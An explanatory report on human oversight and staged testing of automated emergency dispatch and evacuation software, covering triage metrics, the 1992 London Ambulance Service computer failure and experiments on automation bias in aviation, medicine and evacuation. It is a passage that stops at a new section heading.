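# Human oversight and prospective validation of automated emergency dispatch and evacuation routing

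## How emergency decisions are automated, overseen and tested

Emergency dispatch means deciding which unit goes to which incident, and in what order. Evacuation routing means deciding who should leave a threatened area, when they should go and which roads they should take. Computers have supported both for decades, mostly by keeping records and drawing maps. Newer software also transcribes calls, estimates how sick a patient is, ranks waiting patients, answers some calls without a human call-taker and forecasts where a wildfire will spread.

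Mistakes in emergency dispatch and evacuation routing can kill people, so agencies and researchers look to human oversight and prospective validation. Human oversight means that a person can check or overrule the software. Prospective validation means testing the software on events as they happen, under a plan fixed beforehand. Most of the strong evidence on either comes from medical dispatch, and evidence on evacuation is much more limited.

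### From the call to the ambulance

Suppose a woman calls 911, the American emergency number, because her husband has collapsed. A call-taker answers, works out where she is and what has happened, and types the details into the centre's dispatch system. A dispatcher, who in a small centre may be the same person, decides how urgent the case is and picks an ambulance. The call-taker stays on the line until the crew arrives, explaining how to do chest compressions.

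Automation can begin before a call-taker answers. Urgent and trivial calls traditionally wait in the same queue, and a fact sheet from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggests that automated triage (sorting by urgency) could relieve centres when calls surge and staff are short. Some short-staffed centres already use AI to handle non-emergency calls, according to WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). New Orleans uses it to screen some duplicate reports of car crashes when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) reports that non-emergency calls fell by up to 40% at Jeffcom 911 in Colorado and by 36% on average in Monterey County, California. These figures measure the reduction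 in workload but don't show how many of the diverted callers had an emergency. If the software misjudges a call, only the caller, who can insist on speaking to a human, and whoever in the centre is monitoring the automated line can intervene.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes tools that transcribe emergency calls live, pick out words associated with emergencies, show the call-taker a written alert and translate into several languages at once. Some also send keyword notifications directly to responders such as police crime centres.

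The quality of the transcript varies a lot. It is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words the speaker actually said. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of research on medical dispatch, reports that Costa and colleagues got an error rate of 42% from the best of three speech models. On simulated French calls, Nun and colleagues got 36% from the general-purpose model Whisper and 16% from a model they had tuned to that kind of conversation. These models are several years old, and current ones may well do better. The call-taker can catch a bad transcript because she heard the caller herself.

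A classifier can estimate from the transcript or the audio whether the husband's heart has stopped and put an alert on the call-taker's screen, which she can act on or ignore. When there are more patients than ambulances, other models give each patient a risk score and sort the waiting list by it, but the dispatcher can still send an ambulance to someone lower down.

Undertriage gives a case too low a priority, and overtriage gives it too high a priority. A model can be more accurate overall and still make more of the more serious kind of error. Wang and colleagues' model, as Lee and colleagues report it, classified 60.8% of cases correctly, against 47.6% for call-centre specialists. Its overtriage rate was lower than the specialists' (31.1% against 45.7%), but its undertriage rate was higher (8.1% against 6.7%). Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the extra patients who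 wait too long, which accuracy does not measure.

Software can also recommend what to send. Jamal Chu and colleagues predicted ambulance response times to decide when a drone should carry a defibrillator to the scene, and estimated that this could cut the median response from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer flights. A dispatcher who declines a recommendation loses only the time it takes to read it. If a system sent the ambulance by itself, reversing that decision would mean recalling a vehicle already on its way.

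### From the first fire report to cars on the road

The evacuation chain is longer, and more of it lies outside any one control room. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, catalogues the AI products on sale at each link.

A 911 caller may report a wildfire, or image-recognition software may detect signs of one in a camera or satellite feed. Someone has to confirm the fire. A fire-spread model can then simulate how it might grow under different conditions, which helps officials decide when and where to order evacuations. They usually issue warnings and orders to whole evacuation zones, which are drawn in advance. Software stores the zone boundaries and, once an official activates a zone, updates the public map and sends notifications. Generative AI can draft and translate the warnings.

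Traffic models predict where cars will jam in an evacuation and estimate the clearance time, which is the time needed for everyone in an area to get out after the decision to evacuate. Other products calculate routes for buses and emergency vehicles, and drivers can get routes from Google Maps or Waze.

Jensen and colleagues found that AI does the detecting, forecasting, drafting and traffic analysis along this chain, while delivering alerts, issuing orders and moving people remains "largely rules-based or human-driven". Rules-based software follows fixed instructions, such as sending a given text to every phone inside a given boundary. So an official who distrusts a fire forecast can disregard it at any time before the order goes out. After that, correcting a mistake takes a second message to people who may already be in their cars.

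Route guidance is an exception because no emergency official approves the directions on a driver's phone. The driver can ignore them, but probably knows less about the fire than anyone else involved.

### Approving each output or watching the system

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the system's outputs before it takes effect. Software that alerts a call-taker to a cardiac arrest works this way, because the alert does nothing until someone acts on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An automated line for non-emergency calls fits this description if someone is actually watching it.

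The labels describe how a system is designed, and practice can differ. A dispatcher who accepts a hundred recommendations in a row without reading them is nominally in the loop but isn't overseeing the decisions. A ranked list is even harder to classify, because the dispatcher approves the choice of the top patient but nobody approves the order of the rest.

An approval step also cannot catch a cardiac arrest that the software fails to recognise, because no alert appears for anyone to approve or reject. Researchers call it an omission error when an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when an operator acts on wrong automated advice. Both errors stem from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied this bias in laboratory experiments.

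People overseeing an automated system need the means to disagree with it, and what they most lack is often time. In a study reviewed by Lee and colleagues, Byrsell and colleagues found that software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. A dispatcher who spends those 22 seconds double-checking the alert loses all the time the software saved. Surges in calls make this worse, because centres most want automation when their staff have the least attention to spare for supervising it.

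Greenberg and Anderson (2026) note in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* that, in the United States, more than half of local emergency management agencies, which handle evacuations, have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. At such an agency, a plan that relies on a person to monitor an automated system may give that job to someone who is also running the evacuation. Greenberg and Anderson held workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations for Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, and the concerns they report from these conversations include loss of oversight and impaired human judgement.

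The overseer also needs information that does not come from the software. A call-taker who hears the caller can notice that the transcript has dropped the word "not", which a supervisor reading only the transcript would miss. In a wildfire, a map and a forecast that both rely on the same camera network will share its errors, so a radio report from a crew on the ridge is a better check on the map than the forecast is.

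Lee and colleagues argue that dispatchers should keep the final decision and the power to override the software, and that centres should log its outputs, the overrides and the final decisions so that others can audit them. Formal authority may not be enough. If a dispatcher expects to be blamed for overruling a correct alert but not for following a wrong one, it is sensible for her to follow the alerts.

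Training is more useful the more specific it is. Blomberg and colleagues examined the errors of a cardiac arrest detector already in service and found that the cases it missed commonly involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, and language barriers. Call-takers who learn this can give little weight to the lack of an alert in such calls.

Finally, an overseer who rejects the software's output needs a fallback procedure. Lee and colleagues call for set procedures for low-confidence predictions, incomplete audio, outages and disagreement with the model. Outages are a real possibility in a disaster. Most of the emergency management products in the RAND study stop working when the internet connection fails, and 68% of the companies behind them do not publicly advertise round-the-clock technical help. Staff who have not worked without the software for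 years may no longer be able to carry out the manual procedure.

### Three ways to score an alert

Much of the argument about this software turns on three numbers. For any alert there are four possible results. A true positive (TP) is a real case that the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a real case that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a non-case that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a non-case that it leaves alone. From the counts of each:

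Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Call-takers mainly experience positive predictive value, because they see the alerts and have to decide whether to believe them.

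Blomberg and colleagues' detector had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 97.1%, but a positive predictive value of only 17.1%, because cardiac arrests are rare. Together, the three figures imply that about 7 in every 1,000 calls concerned a cardiac arrest. Out of 10,000 calls, then, about 70 are arrests, of which the detector flags 59 and misses 11. It also wrongly flags 2.9% of the other 9,930 calls, or 288, so 59 of the 347 alerts the call-taker sees are correct.

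If the same detector, with the same sensitivity and specificity, ran on calls of which 7% were arrests, perhaps because someone had already filtered out the minor complaints, its positive predictive value would be about 69%. A centre therefore cannot assume that another centre's positive predictive value will apply to it unless their mix of calls is similar.

Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cardiac arrests, so setting it requires weighing the harms of each error. Missing an arrest may delay resuscitation, which is a reason to favour high sensitivity, but Lee and colleagues point out that false alerts also do harm by burdening dispatchers and wearing down their attention.

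### The order of testing

Developers and researchers can test emergency software in stages, learning something from each that they could not learn from the one before. Few products go through every stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Whether the data contain a usable signal; rough error rates | Performance on later events or in other places |
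| Later records from the same site | Whether accuracy holds as patients, wording and protocols change | Whether it holds anywhere else |
| Records from another site | Whether the model copes with other dialects, procedures and disease rates | Delays, gaps and faults in live data |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, speed and number of alerts on live events | What operators would do with the output |
| Limited live use | How operators respond and what the alerts cost them in attention | Whether the software caused any change in results |
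| Randomised trial | The effect on decisions and, with enough cases, on patients | Very rare failures; effects at other sites or years later |
| Monitoring after launch | Gradual decline, rare failures, the effect of updates | What would have happened without the software |

The first three stages are retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on records of past events whose outcomes they already know. This is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk. Researchers typically train the model on some of the records and test it on the rest, which helps detect a model that has only memorised its examples. But both sets of records come from the same centre and reflect its practices, so a pattern peculiar to that centre can look like medical knowledge.

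Lee and colleagues define external validation as testing a model on data independent of its development, for example from another institution or population. They also looked for checks of calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the condition occurs. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. A badly calibrated model may still rank patients in the right order, but a centre that uses it to send an ambulance to everyone above a fixed risk will send too many or too few.

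In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on live events, but operators do not see its output. This is the first stage at which the software must handle dropped audio, half-completed forms and late records. Because the predictions are hidden, they cannot change the outcomes they are compared with. Once dispatchers can see a risk score, a patient with a high score may get an ambulance sooner and recover, which makes the correct warning look like a false alarm.

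A silent trial hides the software's output from operators, so it cannot show how they would respond to it. That requires live use with visible output. Operators may ignore correct alerts, follow wrong ones, or listen less closely because they expect the software to catch what they miss. The simplest measure of their response is compliance, the share of cases in which they do what the system advises, but it is of little use without knowing how often the advice was right. Even a good model may not help operators. In the Copenhagen trial of cardiac arrest alerts, the software was more sensitive than the dispatchers, yet the alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of arrests.

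Limited live use might mean one shift, a few volunteers or a single type of call. If response times fall in those weeks, the cause could be the software, the weather or the extra attention that comes with a pilot. A randomised trial addresses this by selecting at random which cases get the visible output, so that the two groups differ in little else. A silent trial measures the model alone, while a randomised trial measures its effect on decisions and outcomes. Both can count as prospective validation if the plan was fixed beforehand, so a product described as "prospectively validated" may have been through either kind of trial.

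The top levels of this ladder are hard to apply to evacuation software. Large fires are rare and differ from one another, and officials could not withhold a warning from half a town to create a comparison group. The software can still be tested with records, drills, simulations and silent runs during real fires, but these methods mostly don't measure how officials and drivers respond under real danger.

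Lee and colleagues warn that even after a system passes a trial, its performance can decay as dispatch terms, protocols, patients and the supply of ambulances change. They recommend continuous monitoring, periodic recalibration and strict records of which version of a model is running. The version records matter because a software update can, in effect, replace the system that the trial tested.

### Use and evidence in 2026

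*Survey*, a December article by Carey (2026), reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres still considering a purchase, so the share with AI in daily operation is presumably much lower. Respondents wanted to begin with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation, and broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

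A RAND study by Jensen and colleagues identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with some potential use in emergency management. Of these, 53% support disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness, with some overlap. About half were either built for emergency management or had some documented use in it, and more than 40% were general-purpose products. The study relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and did not observe which products agencies use or how well they perform. It also found that verifiable assurance about how companies govern their AI is rare.

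The research is small by comparison. Lee and colleagues searched six databases for studies of AI in medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. From 692 records, they selected 18 studies. Eleven developed a model on past records and tested it internally. None of these reported independent external validation or a calibration check, so they stopped before the third stage in the table above. Lee and colleagues rated all 11 at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in design or analysis could have distorted the results. Two other studies evaluated existing detectors retrospectively, three used simulated calls or scenarios, and two were randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden. Together, the trials showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

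The research is also old for this field. Twelve of the 18 studies appeared between 2021 and 2023, and only two used a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, as the main component. In one of those, Shekhar and colleagues asked GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, which of several ambulance requests should have the highest priority. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% when the paramedics were unanimous. Today's models are far more capable and could do better, but studies would still be needed to show what dispatchers do when a model is wrong. Lee and colleagues left out conference papers and preprints, where much of the newest work on AI appears, so they probably undercounted the research on models. They seem less likely to have missed several large trials.

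The 1,179 products cover everything from flood maps to donor lists, while the two trials concern ambulances, so comparing the two counts would be unfair. But none of the 18 studies covered evacuation routing. The only one on routing dealt with ambulances, and it reported 92.3% accuracy without making clear what counted as an accurate route.

Centres have little official guidance on how much testing to demand. NTIA lists the lack of national standards among the obstacles to using AI well in 911 centres. In October 2025, APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications, announced a standard on the subject, which a working group is still drafting. The group's brief includes training, cybersecurity, legal questions and implementation, according to APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*.

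## The London ambulance dispatch failure of 1992

On Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service put a new computer system in charge of most of its dispatching. The system failed, and by the next afternoon the service had gone back to a partly manual method. At the worst point, emergency calls rang for an average of about ten minutes. The software followed fixed rules, chiefly to send the nearest available ambulance, and used no machine learning.

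The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority oversaw the ambulance service but appointed three outsiders to conduct the inquiry: the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former conciliator of industrial disputes.

### What the computer took over

The service covered about 6.8 million residents and received between 1,300 and 1,600 emergency calls a day, which it had always handled on paper. A control assistant wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using an "activation box", which held a form for each vehicle showing its location and status, as reported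 by the radio operator. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had the radio operator call the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. The method was slow, and staff had to spot duplicate calls from memory.

In the new system, call-takers typed the details of each call into a computer, which looked up the location. Equipment in the ambulances reported their positions, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report each stage of a job. The software proposed the nearest vehicle that its records showed as free. If that vehicle could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could accept the proposal, and the order would appear on the crew's terminal. A specialist allocator had to choose a vehicle only when none could arrive within that time.

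A person still had to accept each of the software's proposals, but the design left little room for disagreement. The software needed almost perfect information about every vehicle, and the inquiry noted that regular attempts to "question or second guess" it would make it less effective.

### Testing before the launch

The service had abandoned an earlier dispatch project, which had cost about £7.5 million, because load tests showed that the system would not cope with its heaviest expected traffic. The tests took place on 26 June and 13 September 1990, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament.

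The successor system never passed an equivalent test. Managers wanted the whole system in use by 8 January 1992 and told bidders the date was not negotiable. Consultants had advised them to allow 19 months for a ready-made package and much longer for anything else. The service chose custom software and signed the contract in August 1991, five months before the deadline.

The first attempt at load testing, in January 1992, was inconclusive because the software was unfinished. Later tests covered separate parts of the system but never the whole. Nobody calculated whether the radio network could carry the extra traffic, and a December 1991 memo postponed a full review of its capacity until after the launch. Nobody tested how the software would handle lost signals and wrong vehicle positions either, although the inquiry thought an automated test could have included them.

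When the January deadline passed, the service began using the system in stages. Call-takers typed in the details of each call, and printers produced slips for the allocators. Vehicle positions and status reports came next, starting in the north-east, where managers thought crews were most supportive. This partial use exposed many faults. An error in a formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, the software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and the radio channels jammed when crews changed shift. Staff corrected vehicle records by hand and overrode bad suggestions, which they could do because each division still had its own allocator, radio operator and dispatcher, with paper copies of the calls.

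In March 1992 the service's systems manager warned in a review that the communications still needed volume testing. The board had asked for the review but never received the warning. The chief executive told the health authority that there was no evidence that the finished software would be unreliable, but little testing had been done that could have produced such evidence. By 26 October the project had logged 1,513 problem reports, of which 81 were unresolved. The service classed two of these as faults that would prevent the system from functioning in live operation until they were fixed. Another 44 were faults expected to worsen the service to patients.

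The service also never did a full parallel run, in which staff would have kept dispatching by the paper method while automatic allocation ran across the whole of London for comparison. The inquiry did not use the term "parallel running", and the months of mixed working came fairly close to it. A few weeks of a full parallel run would have shown how often the proposals were wrong at busy times, without putting patients at risk. Like a silent trial, it would not have shown what happens when people act on the output. Wrong proposals would not have misdirected any ambulances, so they would not have led to the repeat calls and angry crews that did much of the damage in October.

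### 26 and 27 October

The software on 26 October was the same as in the preceding weeks, but the service changed how people worked with it. It removed the paper slips and activation boxes, rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. It began to treat London as one area instead of three. It told staff to use only the computer's proposed allocations and to keep radio conversation to a minimum. Because these changes were made at once, nobody can say how much each contributed to the failure.

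The system went live at seven in the morning, when there were few calls, and staff coped with its errors. The errors increased as calls increased. A crew might forget to press a button, drive through a radio black spot or take a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Each left a wrong entry in the computer, and allocators in the new layout were less able to notice or correct it.

Wrong entries led the computer to send several ambulances to one incident, or to send a distant ambulance when another was closer. As it lost track of vehicles, it had fewer to choose from and had to search further away, which took more processing time. Calls that already had an ambulance reappeared on the waiting list because crews' status signals had not arrived in the expected order.

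The software produced an exception message for a person to resolve whenever events did not match its records. Unresolved messages generated further messages, and the growing queue slowed the system. The messages were not ordered by priority, and they scrolled off the top of the screen before staff could deal with them. At one stage someone cleared the queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The software also stopped anyone else from assigning a vehicle when an allocator clicked on it to see whether it was suitable.

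Restricting radio conversation helped more of the computer's orders get through to the ambulances, but wrong and duplicate orders went uncorrected because controllers and crews were hardly speaking. Crews grew frustrated with the delays and the public's reaction, and the inquiry thought this frustration may have made them less careful about pressing the right buttons.

The failure itself caused most of the apparent surge in calls, because people who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call-takers to answer them. The inquiry found nothing exceptional about demand, although the health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, had blamed "exceptional circumstances" (Hansard, 1992). The service carried fewer emergency patients on each of the two days than on an average day that October, and calls were only 6% above average after an adjustment for repeats.

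Managers had also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the equipment. The inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and considered it at most one cause among many. It concluded that the computer had worked as designed on those two days, but that the design was badly flawed.

### The crash of 4 November

The breakdown a week later was a different kind of failure. The service had returned to its mixed method, with computerised call-taking, printed slips and ambulance stations helping to choose the vehicle. Shortly after two in the morning on 4 November, the system slowed and then locked up. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory every time an ambulance went out, and by that night the memory had run out.

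The backup server did not take over because the supplier had set up automatic switching only for the paperless version of the system, and nobody had tested a server failure while the printers were in use. Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, then switched to paper, telephone and radio. Disruption was small, partly because the failure came at a quiet hour. The inquiry doubted that ordinary testing would have found the memory fault, and a short test would have ended long before the memory ran out. Testing the backup with the printers in use could have revealed that it would not take over.

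Returning permanently to paper was harder. McGrath's *The Golden Circle* describes how the service had removed the conveyor belts to make way for the computer, so it had to employ people to carry handwritten slips across the control room.

### Claims about deaths

The Independent reported that the chief executive had resigned over allegations that up to 20 people may have died because of the October failure, and that some ambulances had taken up to three hours to arrive. The inquiry confirmed that response times were much worse than usual, but it could not determine whether the delays had killed anyone, which is a matter for coroners' courts. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them.

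Some patients may still have died because of the delays. The inquiry did not compare deaths on those two days with deaths on other days, and it is often hard to know whether an earlier ambulance would have saved a particular patient. The figure of 20 is an allegation, and the true number is unknown and could be zero.

### The inquiry's plan and the replacement

The inquiry found "very little wrong" with the general idea of the system, apart from doubts about running all of London as one area, and recommended reintroducing it in stages over as long as four years. Computerised call-taking would come first, with printed slips. Next, allocators would get reliable vehicle locations but still choose ambulances themselves, and the activation box would stay until the new screen was shown to work. Only in the last stage would the software propose ambulances, at first "only as suggestions to human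 allocators". Call-takers could send vehicles on its advice once there was "total confidence" in it. The inquiry set no error rate that would justify such confidence, so managers would have to judge when the software was ready.

The service remained unsafe while it dispatched ambulances by hand. In June 1994, 19 months after it withdrew the computer system, an 11-year-old girl named Nasima Begum died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. According to McGrath, the review that followed criticised the management, the distribution of staff and the almost complete lack of modern technology.

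The replacement, which went live in January and February 1996, handled only call-taking. Control room staff, including some sceptics the service had deliberately chosen, tried prototypes and asked for changes. The system was essentially three data-entry screens, which took nearly nine months to develop. Staff also got the launch moved from December to January to avoid learning a new system on New Year's Eve, the busiest night of the year. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, likewise credit thorough testing, a simple phased introduction and a timetable that depended on users' acceptance. Ambulance crews had no direct part in development, although the inquiry had wanted them to feel that the next system was theirs too.

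Ambulances reached an average of 74% of emergency calls within 14 minutes in 1995 and 91% in the last quarter of 1996. The improvement can't be attributed to the software alone, because the recovery plan also included extra money, new rosters and a redistribution of staff among stations. At the end of 2001, staff were still choosing and sending ambulances largely by hand.

A later switch to new software, in June 2011, also failed. Staff took calls on paper and passed the details to crews by radio until the service went back to its old system the next day, according to Silicon UK. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the service then ran three live tests with real emergency calls before putting the new software into full use in March 2012. The Royal Academy of Engineering judged that the system had since met its operational expectations. Outages still occurred,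 but London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes layered contingency plans for IT failures, often with support from other ambulance services.

### Why the staff could not step in

The control room staff had no confidence in the computer in October 1992 and, if anything, expected it to fail, so automation bias explains little of what happened. But an allocator who suspected that the computer had the wrong location for a vehicle no longer had a slip to check or a radio operator at the next desk who could ask the crew. Checking took time, and more messages scrolled past in the meantime.

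The crashes of November 1992 and June 2011 were easier to handle in one respect, because when a system freezes, it is clear that staff need to switch to paper. On 26 October 1992 the system kept displaying vehicles and proposing ambulances, so there was no obvious moment to stop using it. The people responsible for overseeing it were at their desks throughout, but they had neither the information to tell which entries were wrong nor the time to correct them.

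## Experiments on people who follow wrong advice

The London allocators distrusted their computer but had little means of checking it. In most experiments on automation bias, by contrast, people have reliable information in front of them, and many still follow the machine when it is wrong.

### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew a crude flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the aid was imperfect and assured them that the gauges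 and map were always right.

Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have revealed every error. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

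On average they put the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they did this.

The aid also helped the students who had it. They responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the students without it, because they caught far more of the 88 events that the aid announced correctly. Aviation Today (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits and left out this benefit, which anyone deciding whether to install such an aid would also need to know about.

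Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described by Aviation Today, a display showed a false warning of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone did not justify doing so. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

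### A robot guide in a staged fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would trust a robot during an evacuation. The robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. In the corridor, the robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the door participants had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

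Following the robot may have been reasonable, since the back exit might have been closer or clear of smoke. Some smaller follow-up tests had more troubling results. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that a few participants followed the robot even when it made errors during the emergency itself, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Such errors were still the only thing the researchers found that would deter people from following the robot.

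When the researchers removed the emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, Computerworld (2016) reported. The alarm and smoke therefore seem to have made people discount the mistakes they had just seen. But Robinette and colleagues also suggested that participants may have guessed they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Many were students, who may trust technology more than other people do. So the experiment is weak evidence about how a family would behave in a real fire.

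### Wrong advice in medicine

Medicine has much more evidence. In their 2012 review, *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled some of the earlier studies and estimated that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). If clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice.

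An experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods is the closest to dispatch among recent studies. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. They rated their concern about each of ten patients from 0 to 10. The screen always showed vital signs and laboratory results, and sometimes also an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. Participants performed well if they rated the real emergencies high and the other patients low. More accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means that participants became more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

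In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians had to decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. For the conditions the AI misjudged, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong prediction. When they saw wrong predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments and withheld more necessary ones.

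*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The loss on the three cases with flawed advice was probably larger, since the scores also include the three cases with sound advice. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

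*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

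Other experts have been harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. The decision depended on whether the figure was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement.

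### Why people follow it

An aid that announces problems makes routine checking seem unnecessary, so people may turn their attention to other work. Skitka's experiment with students only partly supports this explanation. Students with the aid missed events on the gauges, but they did no better at their other task, which used a joystick, and found the session just as hard as students without the aid did.

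The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they already viewed AI favourably. A call-taker faces the same kind of extra work when dismissing an alert requires opening a second screen and typing a reason.

People also come to trust an aid that has been right before, which is why Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. In their review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as software improves, its users may get worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

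The evidence on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts abandoned correct judgements about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their wrong answers were further from the truth when they were under pressure.

People may also feel less responsible when they share a job with a machine, much as they tend to put in less effort in a group. The students in Skitka's experiment who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have agreed as a way to explain their mistakes to themselves.

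Aviation Today suggested that people may follow wrong advice because they doubt themselves, not because they trust the machine. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that she has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. The same could happen to a dispatcher who returns from another call to find an unfamiliar recommendation on her screen.

### Ignoring good advice

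People can also err by rejecting correct advice, and frequent false alarms are a likely cause. Only about 17% of the alerts from Blomberg and colleagues' cardiac arrest detector were correct, so a call-taker who dismissed them all would be right about 83% of the time. She might well decide the alerts were a nuisance and then get no help from the correct ones. Missed cases, by contrast, give a sensible operator a reason to keep checking when no alert appears.

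*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) looked for both failures in one experiment. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to it, compared with 18% for the other participants, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

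Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates the problem, because its trial count is about what one would expect if it covered every easier trial with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

They give a real example of the same failure. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

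### A simple model of the team

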